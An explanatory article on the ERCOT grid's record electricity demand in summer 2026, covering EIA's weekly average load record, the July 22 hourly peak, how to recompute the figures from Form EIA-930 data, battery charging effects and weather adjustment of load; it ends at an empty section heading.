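# ERCOT's record weekly electricity load in summer 2026

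## What ERCOT is and what EIA reported

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the main power grid in Texas. In the summer of 2026, homes and businesses on that grid used more electricity than in any earlier summer. On September 3, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, reported that weekly average demand had passed the 2023 record and stayed above it for six weeks. Some trade coverage then incorrectly called this weekly average a peak.

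### The grid and its operator

ERCOT directs power plants and transmission lines, all owned by others, and runs the wholesale market in which generators sell their output. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, a state agency, oversees it. Power lines store almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. ERCOT (2025) describes in its monthly bulletin how this is done in two steps. Every five minutes, security-constrained economic dispatch, a computer program, works out the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading a line. Every four seconds, another system, load frequency control, corrects any remaining mismatch using the grid's frequency, which falls below 60 cycles a second when demand exceeds generation.

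ERCOT's grid carries about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, according to BIC Magazine's *ERCOT increasingly meets rising demand*. El Paso and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas belong to other grids, so ERCOT figures are close to statewide figures but not identical. In the first nine months of 2025, demand on the ERCOT grid was 5% higher than in the same months of 2024 and 23% higher than in the same months of 2021. EIA expected it to grow faster than demand on any other US operator's grid through at least 2026.

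The grid is also largely cut off from its neighbors. ERCOT's generators are not synchronized with those on other grids, and its links to the rest of North America are a few converter stations, known as direct-current ties, which can carry only a small amount of power compared with what Texas uses on a summer afternoon. When demand rises in Texas, plants and batteries in Texas have to meet nearly all of it. The Banner Press, a local newspaper, calls Texas the only state that operates its own power grid. That is a little loose, since New York and California also have single-state operators, but generators in those states are synchronized with others across half a continent, and power flows freely over the state line.

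### Load, peak and average

Load is the electric power that customers draw from the grid at a given moment. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and engineers measure it in watts or, for a grid, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) and gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is power added up over time, so its units include hours, such as kilowatt-hours on a household bill or gigawatt-hours (GWh) for a grid.

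If a house's only appliance is an air conditioner that draws 3 kilowatts, and it runs only from noon to 8 p.m., the house's peak load that day is 3 kilowatts. The air conditioner uses 3 × 8 = 24 kilowatt-hours of energy, which is an average load of 1 kilowatt over 24 hours. If it runs for 16 hours on a hotter day, the peak is still 3 kilowatts, but the energy doubles to 48 kilowatt-hours and the average load doubles to 2 kilowatts. A grid can therefore set a record for average load without setting one for peak load, or the reverse.

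ERCOT (2026) reported 51,550 GWh of generation in its operational overview for July, an average of about 69.3 GW over the month's 744 hours. Generation approximates load here because the grid trades so little electricity with its neighbors. The highest single hour of the month was 91.1 GW, so the load factor, which is the average divided by the peak, was about 76%. A load factor near 100% would mean that customers drew almost the same power at all hours.

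Grid operators usually state a peak as the average load over one clock hour. In an ERCOT table, "hour ending 18" means the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. EIA's September notice uses weekly average load, which is the mean of all 168 hourly loads in the week.

### From the June forecast to the July peak

At a board meeting on June 2, ERCOT officials forecast a summer peak of roughly 92.2 GW, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas grid operators project confidence despite expectation to break energy demand records* (2026). That was about 8% above the record of 85.5 GW, set on August 10, 2023, and 10% above the 2025 peak of 83.7 GW. ERCOT based its forecast on an expectation that the summer would be warmer than the last and on "significant load growth", according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand*. Dan Woodfin, the vice president of system operations, told the board that the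 weather outlook was more uncertain than usual. In the written forecast, ERCOT wrote only that demand "may surpass" the old peak, as quoted in CultureMap San Antonio's *ERCOT warns Texas grid could hit record peak demand this summer* (2026).

There was little sign in June of the record to come. ERCOT (2026) reported in its overview for that month that the highest hourly load was 82,772 MW, below even the 2025 peak.

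ERCOT's load set a record on two consecutive days, reaching 87.4 GW on Tuesday, July 21, and 91.3 GW on Wednesday, July 22, according to data used by S&P Global (2026). Over the previous five years, load on those two dates had averaged about 73 GW. Dallas reached 106°F on both days, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Temperature & Precipitation Review July 2026* (2026). The heat wave then ended. Published figures for the July 22 peak range from 91,089 MW to 91.3 GW, depending on the data series. ERCOT's preliminary figure in the July overview is 91,134 MW.

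EIA covered the peak on August 3 in a short notice, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (Mey, 2026), which put it at 91.1 GW at 6 p.m. Central time, 6% above the 2023 record. The figure came from EIA's Hourly Electric Grid Monitor, a public database of the hourly load that grid operators report. Mey wrote that the peak came during a heat wave and that another heat wave could push load higher before the summer ended. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator north of ERCOT, set its own record of 57.9 GW on July 27.

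### A hot August and a record average

The old peak was soon an ordinary afternoon. On July 30 Doug Lewin, who leads energy market development in Texas for Google, counted seven days that month on which load had passed the pre-2026 record. By August 23 it had done so 26 times in 34 days, including every day from August 11, according to FactSet's *ERCOT prices remain steady despite record load* (2026). (FactSet dates the earlier record to 2024. ERCOT and EIA both date it to August 2023.)

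August was hot across Texas, especially in the north. ERCOT's *Monthly Temperature & Precipitation Review August 2026* (2026) covers four cities and defines "normal" as the average for 2011 to 2025. Dallas averaged 91.3°F, 4.1°F above normal, and had its third-warmest August since 1899, with a trace of rain. Houston also had its third-warmest August on record, though it was only 1.4°F above normal. Austin was also 1.4°F above normal, and San Antonio was 0.9°F above. The most intense heat came between August 22 and 24. Austin, San Antonio and Houston had their hottest readings of the month on the 22nd, and Dallas reached 109°F on both the 23rd and 24th. Houston and San Antonio got most of their August rain on the 28th.

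On August 18, ERCOT forecast that load would exceed July's record peak on each of the five days from August 20 to 24, by nearly 1 GW toward the end (Rosenthal and Hast, 2026, *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags*, Bloomberg). Load did not reach a new peak, but the long run of hot days produced a record average, which EIA reported in its second notice, on September 3.

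*Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026) reported that hourly load averaged 74.5 GW in the week ending August 22, the highest weekly average yet, and 73.7 GW the following week. All six weeks ending July 25 through August 29 exceeded the previous record of 70.0 GW, set in 2023. The 74.5 GW peak was 6% above that record and 10% above the highest week of summer 2025, which puts that 2025 week at about 68 GW.

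An average load of 74.5 GW over 168 hours comes to about 12,500 GWh, some 750 GWh more than in the record week of 2023. The record peak came on July 22, in the first of the six weeks. The highest weekly average came four weeks later, in a week when no hour reached the July 22 peak.

### "Weekly average peak load"

The trade publication Utility Dive (2026) and the American Public Power Association (2026) both covered the September notice and quoted EIA's wording correctly. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) mistakenly says that ERCOT's "weekly average peak loads" beat the 2023 record for six weeks. The forecasting firm posted this news item on September 9, and it shares several sentences with the Utility Dive story.

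EIA reported the average load for the week. A weekly average peak load, which averages the highest hour of each of the seven days, would be far larger. In *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*, Wamsted and Feaster (2026) averaged the daily peaks over all of August and got 87.8 GW, about 13 GW above EIA's figure for the record week. They write for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank that argues for the move to clean energy. The table compares the two kinds of peak with the weekly average.

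| Measure | 2023 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single hour | 85.5 GW | 91.1 GW | 6.5% |
| Average of the daily peaks in August | 82.7 GW | 87.8 GW | 6.2% |
| Highest weekly average load | 70.0 GW | 74.5 GW | 6.4% |

The increase over 2023 is close to 6% in every row, so "about 6%" is a fair summary. The 74.5 GW figure is a weekly average, and comparing it with the August 2023 peak of 85.5 GW would wrongly suggest that demand in Texas fell. It also understates the most that power plants must supply, by more than 16 GW on a day like July 22. The weekly average is useful for questions such as how much energy customers used or how much fuel the plants burned to supply it.

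### What EIA said about the cause

The September notice is only a few sentences long, and just one is about causes. In it, Mey writes that sustained high temperatures "have contributed to" persistently high demand. That wording allows for other causes, but Mey names none. ERCOT had given its board a broader explanation in June, citing both load growth and the weather.

Mey mentions data centers only at the end of the notice, noting that ERCOT is auditing proposals to connect new ones after Governor Greg Abbott put a moratorium on such connections. Proposed data centers that have not connected draw no power, so they could not have added to the load in August. EIA did not link the record to data centers, but it did not rule out a link either, and the notice contains no estimate of how much power existing data centers used.

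### September and the autumn

Load stayed high after EIA's six weeks ended. By Wamsted and Feaster's count, July, August and September 2026 were the three highest months for generation in ERCOT's history. Each exceeded 50 million megawatt-hours (50,000 GWh), which only August 2023 had done before 2026. August 2026 was the highest at 54.4 million, an average of about 73 GW, which was above the average for the best single week of 2023. Over September's 720 hours, more than 50 million megawatt-hours is an average above 69.4 GW. That is close to the old weekly record, so at least one September week probably passed 70.0 GW as well. The six-week run may therefore have lasted longer; EIA's count stops at August 29 because that was the end of the last full week before the notice. Demand over the first nine months of the year was 5.4% higher than in the same months of 2025.

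The July 22 peak was still the record in late October, according to Wamsted and Feaster. A higher peak in November is unlikely because load in Texas is greatest when air conditioning use is highest. ERCOT's June forecast of 92.2 GW was therefore about 1 GW too high.

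## Checking the record against the hourly data

EIA publishes the hourly figures behind its weekly averages, so readers can recompute the record in a spreadsheet. Choosing the right 168 hours and comparing the result with earlier figures that measure the same thing take more care than the arithmetic.

### Who reports the data

The figures come from Form EIA-930. Federal law requires every balancing authority in the 48 contiguous states to file it. A balancing authority keeps electricity supply and demand equal on its part of the grid. ERCOT is the balancing authority for most of Texas.

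Under EIA's instructions for the form, the operator submits two files. It adds each hour's demand to a same-day file within 60 minutes of the hour's end. By 7 a.m. Eastern time, it also submits a daily file that repeats the previous day's demand and adds generation by source and the power that crossed the grid's borders. EIA therefore receives each hour's demand twice, and the two values can differ if the operator revised its data overnight (EIA, 2016).

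No meter measures the demand of a whole grid. Operators measure what power plants put out and what flows over the ties to other grids, and then subtract:

demand = net generation − net exports

If Texas plants generate 75.2 GW in an hour and 0.2 GW flows out of the state, demand is 75.0 GW. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide by a group that cleans and republishes the data, notes that the generation figures usually leave out rooftop solar. A house that runs on its own panels at noon therefore adds nothing to load. The 74.5 GW record is the power customers drew from the grid, which is somewhat less than they used.

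An operator that lacks final data at the deadline sends its best estimate and corrects it within three days, or as soon as it has the actual values. It has 30 days to correct unexpected errors of more than 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour. EIA posts each operator's figures as it receives them, including gaps and implausible values, and substitutes its own estimates only in regional and national totals. Mey published the weekly record on September 3, five days after the last of the six weeks ended. ERCOT still had time to make corrections then, so a fresh download may give a slightly different average.

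### Computing a weekly average

EIA offers the data as six-month files, as a spreadsheet for each operator, and through a web service that programs can query. The six-month files are best for a search through every earlier week. They begin in July 2015, which is early enough, because load in Texas was much lower then. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take the column of actual demand for ERCOT, whose code in the files is ERCO. Ignore the day-ahead forecast.
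2. Convert the time stamps. EIA marks each value with the end of its hour in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of Texas in summer. The hour from midnight to 1 a.m. in Texas on August 16 has the stamp 06:00 UTC.
3. Fix the week. EIA's weeks end on Saturdays, so the week ending August 22 began on Sunday, August 16. Its first stamp is 06:00 UTC on August 16 and its last is 05:00 UTC on August 23.
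4. Count the values. There should be 168, and any gap needs an estimate before the next step.
5. Add the values and divide by 168.
6. Do the same for every earlier week, and rank the results.

Mey does not mention a time zone in the notice. Local time is the most likely choice, because EIA's daily data run from midnight to midnight local time.

### Working the numbers

Load in the record week averaged 4.5 GW more than in the previous record week. Over 168 hours, the difference is 756 GWh (0.76 million MWh), roughly what four large nuclear reactors produce in a week.

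The estimate of about 68 GW for the highest-load week of 2025 comes from dividing 74.5 by 1.10, which gives 67.7. It is imprecise because Mey uses whole percentages and does not always round them to the nearest one. For example, the August notice gives the rise from 85.5 to 91.1 GW as 6%, but it is slightly over 6.5%. If "10%" can mean anything from 9.5% to just under 11%, the average load that week was between 67.1 and 68.1 GW.

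Monthly energy totals provide a rough check, since a month's generation divided by its hours should be a little below the average for its highest-load week. The totals in the table come from ERCOT (2024) for August 2023, ERCOT (2025) for August 2025, and *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* (Wamsted and Feaster) for August 2026.

| Month | Generation | Average over 744 hours | Best week that year |
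|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 50,250 GWh | 67.5 GW | 70.0 GW |
| August 2025 | 49,417 GWh | 66.4 GW | about 68 GW |
| August 2026 | 54,400 GWh | 73.1 GW | 74.5 GW |

The highest-load week is 1 to 3 GW above the August average in all three years, so EIA's weekly figures are plausible. Mey gives averages for only two of the six record weeks, 74.5 and 73.7 GW. The other four must be between 70.0 and 74.5 GW, and the hourly data would show whether any beat the 2023 record only narrowly.

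### Why the July 22 peak has three values

The published figures for the July 22 peak (91,089, 91,134 and 91,308 MW) differ by at most 219 MW, or about 0.25%, because of the length of the interval and the quality of the meters.

The 91,308 MW figure in *Another Record Bites the Dust* (2026), by the grid data company Grid Status, is probably a reading over a few minutes. Load varies within an hour, so its highest moment exceeds the hourly average. Grid Status does not state the interval, but it puts the July 21 peak of 87,533 MW about 1.5 GW above the peak of August 20, 2024. For that day in 2024, *ERCOT breaks all-time demand record Tuesday* (Terry, 2024) reported 85,931 MW at 4:50 p.m. from ERCOT's public display, while the highest hourly average was 85,559 MW. The July 21 peak is 1.6 GW above the first figure and 2.0 GW above the second, which fits a short reading better than an hourly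 one.

Both 91,089 and 91,134 MW are hourly averages. Wamsted and Feaster use 91,089 and FactSet has 91,090, and both numbers appear to come from data ERCOT collects while running the grid. The 91,134 MW figure, for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m., comes from preliminary settlement. Settlement is how ERCOT works out what each company in the market owes or earns. In a statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Texas likely sets new power demand record during extreme heat*, ERCOT explained that settlement values come from "higher quality (more accurate) meters" and then become the official hourly demand. EIA's 91.1 GW is consistent with either figure.

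ERCOT mixed the two hourly figures in its July overview. It gave the peak as 91,134 MW and the margin over the 2023 record of 85,508 MW as 5,581 MW. The difference is actually 5,626 MW, and a margin of 5,581 MW fits a peak of 91,089 MW. The same sentence gives a margin of 9,400 MW over July 2025, which does fit 91,134 MW. ERCOT presumably updated the peak but not the first margin. The 45 MW error is minor, but it can confuse anyone who tries to calculate the peak from that margin.

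### The competing records of 2023 and 2024

Some sources date the old record to August 10, 2023, and others to August 20, 2024. They differ because ERCOT's first figure for 2024 was slightly too high. The table shows how the hourly peaks changed as better data arrived.

| Day of peak | First hourly figure | Preliminary settlement | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 10, 2023 | 85,435 MW | 85,464 MW | 85,508 MW |
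| August 20, 2024 | 85,559 MW | 85,199 MW | 85,245 MW |
| July 22, 2026 | 91,089 MW | 91,134 MW | not in the July overview |

Texas Scorecard reported the first figure for the 2023 peak, and ERCOT (2023) reported the preliminary settlement figure. Both revisions raised the figure. Insurance Journal (2024) reported a 2024 peak of 85,559 MW as an unofficial record, 51 MW above the old one. Settlement then lowered the 2024 figure by 360 MW, which made the 2023 peak the record again.

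ERCOT published the lower figure for 2024 on September 17, 2024, but its *Commercial Markets Update* (2024), a paper for its board in early October, still listed 85,559 MW as the all-time record. The paper compared it with 85,464 MW for 2023, which ERCOT had also replaced by then. FactSet was still using 85,559 MW in August 2026. The correct record before 2026 is 85,508 MW, from August 10, 2023.

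Settlement revisions erased a 51 MW margin. The July 2026 margin was about 5,600 MW, more than 15 times the largest revision in the table, so later corrections will not change which year holds the record.

### Battery charging and the statistics

A battery draws power from the grid when it charges, as a customer does, but it returns most of that energy within hours. A load figure that includes both the charging at noon and the air conditioners that run on the stored power in the evening counts the same energy twice. The amounts are large. Batteries on the ERCOT grid were charging at more than 10.5 GW on the morning of July 4, 2026, according to Energy GPS's *Record-Breaking Holiday Week* (2026).

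Until December 2025, ERCOT's real-time load figures included this charging. On December 5, ERCOT introduced a new market design, RTC+B, in which its dispatch program schedules energy and reserves together. From that day, its public load figures excluded charging, though few people noticed. Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026) showed the change by comparing real-time load with the settlement load that ERCOT publishes weeks later. Before the switch, real-time load was higher, and battery charging explained almost the whole gap. By October 2025, the gap averaged 0.9 to 1 GW over a day. After the switch, the gap was no longer related to charging.

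Counting battery charging as load changes which day was the busiest of the summer. Customers' load peaked on July 22, but Grid Status found that load and charging together were higher on July 30. In earlier summers, high prices at the peak gave battery operators a strong reason not to charge then. On July 30, prices at many points on the grid were below $10 per MWh, so a large share of the batteries were charging. Over the last 12 days of July, charging at the daily load peak ranged from less than 0.5 GW to more than 2 GW.

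Joshua Rhodes, a research scientist at the University of Texas, noted in S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026) that the battery fleet as a whole was also charging when load peaked on July 22. The 91.1 GW record is therefore the most that customers used in one hour, and power plants had to produce somewhat more to charge the batteries.

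EIA's weekly series should not have changed in December 2025, because EIA instructs operators to leave battery charging out of demand and subtract it from generation. In EIA's example, a solar plant generates 20 MWh in an hour, of which 3 MWh charges a battery, 5 MWh goes to a neighboring grid and 12 MWh goes to customers. The operator should report demand of 12 MWh and net generation of 17 MWh. An operator that cannot separate the charging may leave it in demand, but must then report the amount under a separate code.

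EIA's figure for the July 22 peak agrees with ERCOT's load without battery charging, which is good evidence that ERCOT left charging out of its reports to EIA in 2026. It is less certain that ERCOT did so in earlier years, when its own real-time load included charging. If EIA's older figures do include charging, they are too high. The 2026 record would still stand, but load would have grown more than EIA reported. The gap of about 1 GW in October 2025 came from a battery fleet of about 16 GW, so the 5.1 GW fleet of 2023 might have averaged roughly 0.3 GW of charging. Subtracting that would lower the 2023 record week from 70.0 to 69.7 GW and raise the increase to 2026 from 4.5 to 4.8 GW. Subtracting about 1 GW from the highest week of 2025 would raise EIA's 10% increase to nearly 12%.

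Public data can settle whether EIA's hourly demand figures include battery charging. The test is to compare them with ERCOT's settlement load for the same hours on some sunny middays in summer 2025, when batteries charge hardest. If EIA's figures are higher by several gigawatts, they include charging.

### What an average shows that a peak does not

Peak load and energy use can move in opposite directions. Peak hourly load in August 2025 was 1,566 MW lower than in August 2024, yet generation over the month was 0.3% higher. The August peaks of 2023 and 2024 were almost equal, but generation in 2024 was 2% lower.

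Load factor, the average load divided by the peak, was 79% in August 2023, 78% in August 2024 and 79% in August 2025. It was lower in July 2026, at 76%, because the July 22 peak was so far above load in the rest of the month. The lowest load that July was 51.4 GW.

The week with the record load must have had a higher load factor than the week with the record peak, although EIA published neither figure. The week ending July 25 contained the 91.1 GW peak and averaged less than 74.5 GW, so its load factor was below 82%. The week ending August 22 averaged 74.5 GW and had no hour as high as 91.1 GW, so its load factor was above 82%. Load was flatter in the August week, with lower afternoon peaks than on July 22 and higher load in the other hours.

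A weekly average is also harder to distort than a peak. One unusual afternoon can set a peak record but barely changes an average over 168 hours. Some large customers cut their use when they expect a monthly peak, because their transmission charges depend on their use during it. This lowers the peak but has little effect on the week's average. The average also includes weekends, when national demand tends to be lower, according to EIA. Heat can cancel that effect. On Sunday, August 20, 2023, load passed 85,116 MW, within 0.4 GW of that summer's record.

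The daily peak averaged 87,810 MW in August 2026, which was 6.2% higher than in August 2023 and 2.3 GW above the old record, set in the highest hour of 2023. Daily peaks exceeded that record on all but five days of the month. High afternoon load was therefore routine, but daily peaks don't measure load at night.

August's generation rose by 8.3% between the same two years, while daily peaks rose by 6.2%. This is only weak evidence that load grew faster at night and in the morning than in the afternoon, because battery charging may account for part of the difference. If the monthly total counts battery discharge as generation, it exceeds customers' load by the energy used for charging, which was small in 2023 and probably averaged more than 1 GW in 2026. Allowing for this reduces the rise to about 7%.

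### Errors to watch for

Most mistakes in reproducing the record change the result by less than 1 GW, so the wrong figure still looks reasonable. The error sizes below are illustrative and depend on the hours involved.

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reading UTC stamps as Texas time | Shifts the week by five hours. If load on the two Saturday evenings differs by 5 GW, the average is off by 0.15 GW. |
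| Ending the week on a Sunday | Swaps one Sunday for another. If their averages differ by 3 GW, the weekly average is off by 0.4 GW. |
| Treating a missing 90 GW hour as zero | Lowers the average by 0.5 GW. |
| Comparing 2026 load with ERCOT's real-time load for 2025 | Understates growth by up to 1 GW, because only the 2025 figures include battery charging. |
| Comparing the 74.5 GW average with the 85.5 GW peak of 2023 | Turns a 6% increase into a 13% decrease. |

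Some dates in news reports are also ambiguous or seem wrong. Utility Dive wrote of "the week of Aug. 22", which could mean the week that began that day, but EIA's record week ended then. Fox 7 Austin gave 87,403 MW as the unofficial record for a Wednesday, but the figure matches the peak on Tuesday, July 21.

Some analysts use a rolling window, finding the 168 consecutive hours with the highest average load, regardless of the starting hour. The result is never lower than the highest Sunday-to-Saturday average and is usually a little higher. Either method is fine if applied to every year, but a rolling figure for 2026 is not comparable with EIA's 70.0 GW for 2023.

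ERCOT's load figure excludes battery charging, but its table of generation by fuel can make charging seem included. The table shows charging as a negative number, so the sum of all its entries roughly equals load. To test whether load includes charging, Grid Status recommends adding up the sources without it. That total exceeds load by the amount the batteries are taking in.

Finally, EIA's hourly generation figures do not add up to the totals in its monthly and annual reports. EIA explains that the hourly data cover only generators that a balancing authority manages or can see, while the other reports include more plants. This mismatch does not mean that the weekly record is wrong.

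## Separating hot weather from underlying growth

Mey links the August record to sustained heat, but Texas also has more homes, factories and data centers than in 2023. To separate the two causes, analysts estimate weather-adjusted load, or what load would have been under a fixed set of weather conditions. Energy GPS's *Measuring ERCOT Demand* calls this "structural demand".

### Why heat raises load

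Load in Texas is lowest on mild days and rises in hotter or colder weather, as people turn on air conditioning or heating. A chart on the climate website Skeptical Science, adapted from work by the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, plots average load on each day of 2023 against the average temperature where Texans live. Load was lowest at 60 to 70°F.

An air conditioner has to remove heat as fast as it enters the building. On a hotter day, more heat enters, and the air conditioner needs more electricity to move each unit of heat outdoors. Load therefore rises with temperature until most air conditioners are running continuously, after which each additional degree adds less.

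Humidity increases the electricity air conditioners use, because they also condense water out of the air, which takes energy without lowering the room's temperature. A humid 95°F afternoon in Houston can therefore require more power than a dry one.

Warm nights have little effect on the afternoon peak, but they raise the weekly average a lot because most of the week's 168 hours fall outside the afternoon. According to the National Weather Service, Abilene had 13 days in August 2023 with a low of 80°F or higher and San Angelo had 10, both records for August. On such nights buildings don't cool down, and air conditioners run until morning.

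Heat also builds up over several days because walls, roofs and the ground store it. Forecasters allow for this by including lagged temperatures, those from earlier hours or days. *Assessing the Shortfall Risk of GB Electricity Grid* (2026) describes the "effective temperature" that Britain's grid operator uses, which combines the average temperature over the last four hours with the effective temperature at the same hour the day before. For example, if the two parts have equal weight and the effective temperature starts at 95°F, a four-hour average that jumps to 105°F and returns to that level every afternoon produces an effective temperature of 100°F on the first day, 102.5°F on the second and 103.75°F on the third. The third afternoon puts more strain on the grid than the first, even though both are equally hot. The British model is for winter heating, but the same reasoning applies to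 cooling.

### How to adjust load for weather

The method is a regression, which finds the equation that best fits past load and weather. It has four steps:

1. Average the temperatures across the grid's territory, weighting each place by its population. A degree in Houston affects millions of air conditioners, and a degree in the desert affects few.
2. Count only the degrees above a threshold at which cooling starts.
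3. Fit several years of hourly load to those degrees, with terms for humidity, recent heat, hour and type of day.
4. Compare the years at equal weather.

A simple version of the equation is:

L = a + b × max(0, T − T₀) + c × P + k × H + G + e

- L is load in a given hour, in GW.
- a is the usual load for that hour and type of day (weekday, weekend or holiday) in mild, dry weather.
- T is the population-weighted temperature and T₀ is the threshold, about 65°F. The term max(0, T − T₀) is the number of degrees above the threshold, or zero in cooler hours.
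- b is the load that each of those degrees adds, in GW.
- P is the average number of degrees above the threshold over the previous 48 hours, and c is the load that each adds.
- H is a measure of humidity, such as the dew point, and k is the load that each unit of it adds.
- G is growth since a base year at equal weather. It has one value for each year and is zero in the base year.
- e is the error, the part of load that the other terms do not explain.

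The difference in G between two years is the underlying growth. Weather-adjusted load is actual load plus the change in the equation's result when normal values of T, P and H replace the actual ones.

Readers can build such a model from the hourly demand data in Form EIA-930, which are also the basis of EIA's weekly record. *Using Temperature Sensitivity to Estimate Shiftable Electricity Demand* (2021) modeled that demand using degrees above and below a threshold temperature, the hour, the day of the week and the time of year. It weighted temperatures by population, using a map with squares about 1 km wide. In most regions, load was lowest near 18°C (64°F).

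ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) describes a separate model for each of eight weather zones, fitted to data from January 2019 to May 2024. The candidate terms include temperature, its square and its cube, as well as lagged values of all three. The squared and cubed terms allow for a curved relationship between temperature and load. The models account for growth using the number of premises, meaning homes, businesses and industrial sites with electric service.

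In the same document, ERCOT ran its 2025 forecast with the actual weather of each year from 2008 to 2024, holding the economy fixed. The forecast summer peak ranged from 78,594 MW with the weather of 2021 to 85,006 MW with that of 2011, the hottest summer on record. Weather alone could therefore move the peak by about 6.4 GW, or 8%.

A quicker check is a backcast, which runs actual weather through an existing model and compares the result with actual load. ERCOT's *Load Forecast* page reports one for each month to test the model. If a model fitted to earlier years underestimates load month after month, growth is a likely reason, because a backcast has no weather forecast errors.

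No method can divide an increase in load exactly between heat and growth, because their effects multiply. Suppose cooling takes 30 GW, the number of buildings rises by 5%, and hotter weather raises each building's cooling use by 10%. Cooling load then rises by 15.5%, or 4.65 GW. Heat alone would have added 3 GW and growth alone 1.5 GW, and the remaining 0.15 GW arises only because both happened together.

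### A worked example: July 2022 and July 2026

S&P Global published population-weighted temperatures, calculated by the forecasting firm CustomWeather, for the two record days of July 2026. The average was 89.9°F on July 21 and 91.5°F on July 22, compared with long-term averages of 85.5°F and 85.8°F. The hottest day on record was July 19, 2022, at 93.8°F.

Load in July 2022 never exceeded 80,148 MW, according to ERCOT (2023), so it cannot have been higher than that on the 19th. Both dates were weekdays. Leaving out humidity and earlier heat, which the published figures do not cover, the equation reduces to:

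growth = (91.1 − 80.1) − b × (91.5 − 93.8) = 11.0 + 2.3b

Between July 21 and 22, 2026, the temperature rose by 1.6°F and peak load by 3.9 GW, which gives an estimate for b of 2.4 GW per degree. This estimate is probably too high, because part of the second day's load came from heat stored on the first. If b is between 1.2 and 2.4 GW per degree, underlying growth over the four years was between 13.8 and 16.5 GW. Even if b were zero, growth would be at least 11 GW, or 14%, because the grid carried that much more load on a cooler day.

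Voluntary cuts in electricity use complicate any comparison of peaks. Large customers trying to lower their transmission charges aim their cuts at the four coincident peaks (4CP), one in each month from June to September, and cryptocurrency miners also shut down when power is expensive. *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review* (Woodfin and Collins, 2025) estimates that miners cut 3,151 MW around the peak of August 18, 2025, and that other 4CP cuts came to 1,501 MW. It estimates that without these cuts, that day's peak would have been 88.5 GW instead of 83.9 GW. If customers cut as much in July 2022 and nothing on July 22, 2026, the calculation overstates growth by almost 4.7 GW, and at least 6.3 GW of growth would remain after correcting for this.

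*July 2026 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026), a presentation to an ERCOT market committee, reported that the base forecast for 2026 to 2031 would be 3.1 to 3.3 GW higher without the cuts from the 4CP response. A smaller complication is that the city of Lubbock finished moving its load to the ERCOT grid by the end of 2023. The load that moved after July 2022 raised ERCOT's total without any new electricity use.

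### The weather of 2023, 2025 and 2026

*2026 Preliminary Summer Weather Outlook* (Coleman, 2026) ranks June through September 2023 as the second hottest of 131 Texas summers since 1895. August was the hottest month. It averaged 88.3°F statewide, making it the hottest August since at least 2000 (Texas Water Development Board, 2023).

August 2026 was also hot, but less so in most large cities. The table lists ERCOT's rankings alongside those in *Looking Back* (Allerman and Trivedi), a review by the energy data company Enverus. The Houston temperature for 2023 comes from a National Weather Service report (Fowler, 2023).

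| City | August 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | warmest on record (91.0°F) | 3rd warmest (87.8°F) |
| San Antonio | warmest on record | 6th warmest (88.4°F) |
| Austin | 2nd warmest | 5th warmest (89.4°F) |
| Dallas | 3rd warmest | 3rd warmest (91.3°F) |

Each ranking was made in the year it describes. Dallas was about equally hot in both Augusts, but the other three cities were cooler in 2026, Houston by more than 3°F.

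July 2026 was even milder, apart from the two record days. ERCOT reported that the month was 1.3°F below normal in Austin and 1.0°F below in San Antonio, but 0.1°F above in Houston and 1.4°F above in Dallas.

ERCOT defines a normal summer by a 2011 to 2025 baseline, a period that was itself hot. Coleman noted that only 11 of the 131 summers on record were above normal by that standard, so a normal summer would rank as the 12th hottest. A fixed baseline also leaves out climate change and any extremes that did not occur during the baseline period. *The Impact of Neglecting Climate Change and Variability on ERCOT's Forecasts* (Lee and Dessler, 2022) criticized ERCOT on these grounds for basing its short-term assessments on the weather of the previous two decades.

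Summer 2025 was the 26th hottest since 1895 but the mildest since 2021. Dallas reached 100°F on only 7 days, the fewest since 2007, and Houston on 8. Woodfin and Collins attributed the milder weather mainly to rain. June and July together were the 15th wettest on record, and July was only the 72nd hottest. Yet load stayed close to its 2023 level, which they took as a sign of rising demand.

Growth measured from 2025 is inflated because mild weather that year hid growth that had already happened, until the heat returned in 2026. The record week was 10% above the highest week of 2025 but only 6% above that of 2023, despite two more years of growth. The increase for July is also inflated. ERCOT reported that generation rose 7.7% between July 2025 and July 2026, but July 2025 was one of the mildest Julys in recent years.

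### Load and temperature by region

Grid Status plotted load against temperature in ERCOT's weather regions and compared the years. Load at similar temperatures had risen in several regions, most clearly in Southern, South Central and West. The increase was several thousand megawatts in South Central, which includes Austin and San Antonio.

This is a visual version of the equation's comparison at equal temperature. It is good evidence against hotter afternoons having caused the whole increase, and working region by region keeps a hot day in Dallas from distorting the result for the Rio Grande Valley. But a plot of load against temperature does not control for humidity, warm nights or earlier hot days. Voluntary cuts in electricity use can also shift the points. If customers cut their use less in 2026 because prices were low, load would be higher at the same temperature even without new customers.

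The method also does not show who is using the extra power. The West region is an exception because it is small and mostly residential, so a large new data center in Abilene stands out. In South Central, the same pattern could come from houses, factories or data centers. Grid Status named the regions where growth was most obvious, so demand in other regions may have grown too.

A fuller version of the plot could narrow down the cause. Data centers and oil pumps draw similar power in all weather, so they would raise load about as much at 70°F as at 100°F. New houses would add much more on hot days. Comparing the increase at both temperatures would show which kind of growth dominated in each region.

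Load in the Far West region, which contains the Permian Basin oilfields, needs little adjustment for weather, so a rise there is mostly underlying growth. ERCOT's 2025 forecast described the region's load as relatively consistent across different weather. ERCOT used past weather to produce a high-demand case for other regions, but it could not do this for the Far West and used a high economic forecast instead.

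### Population, industry and oilfields

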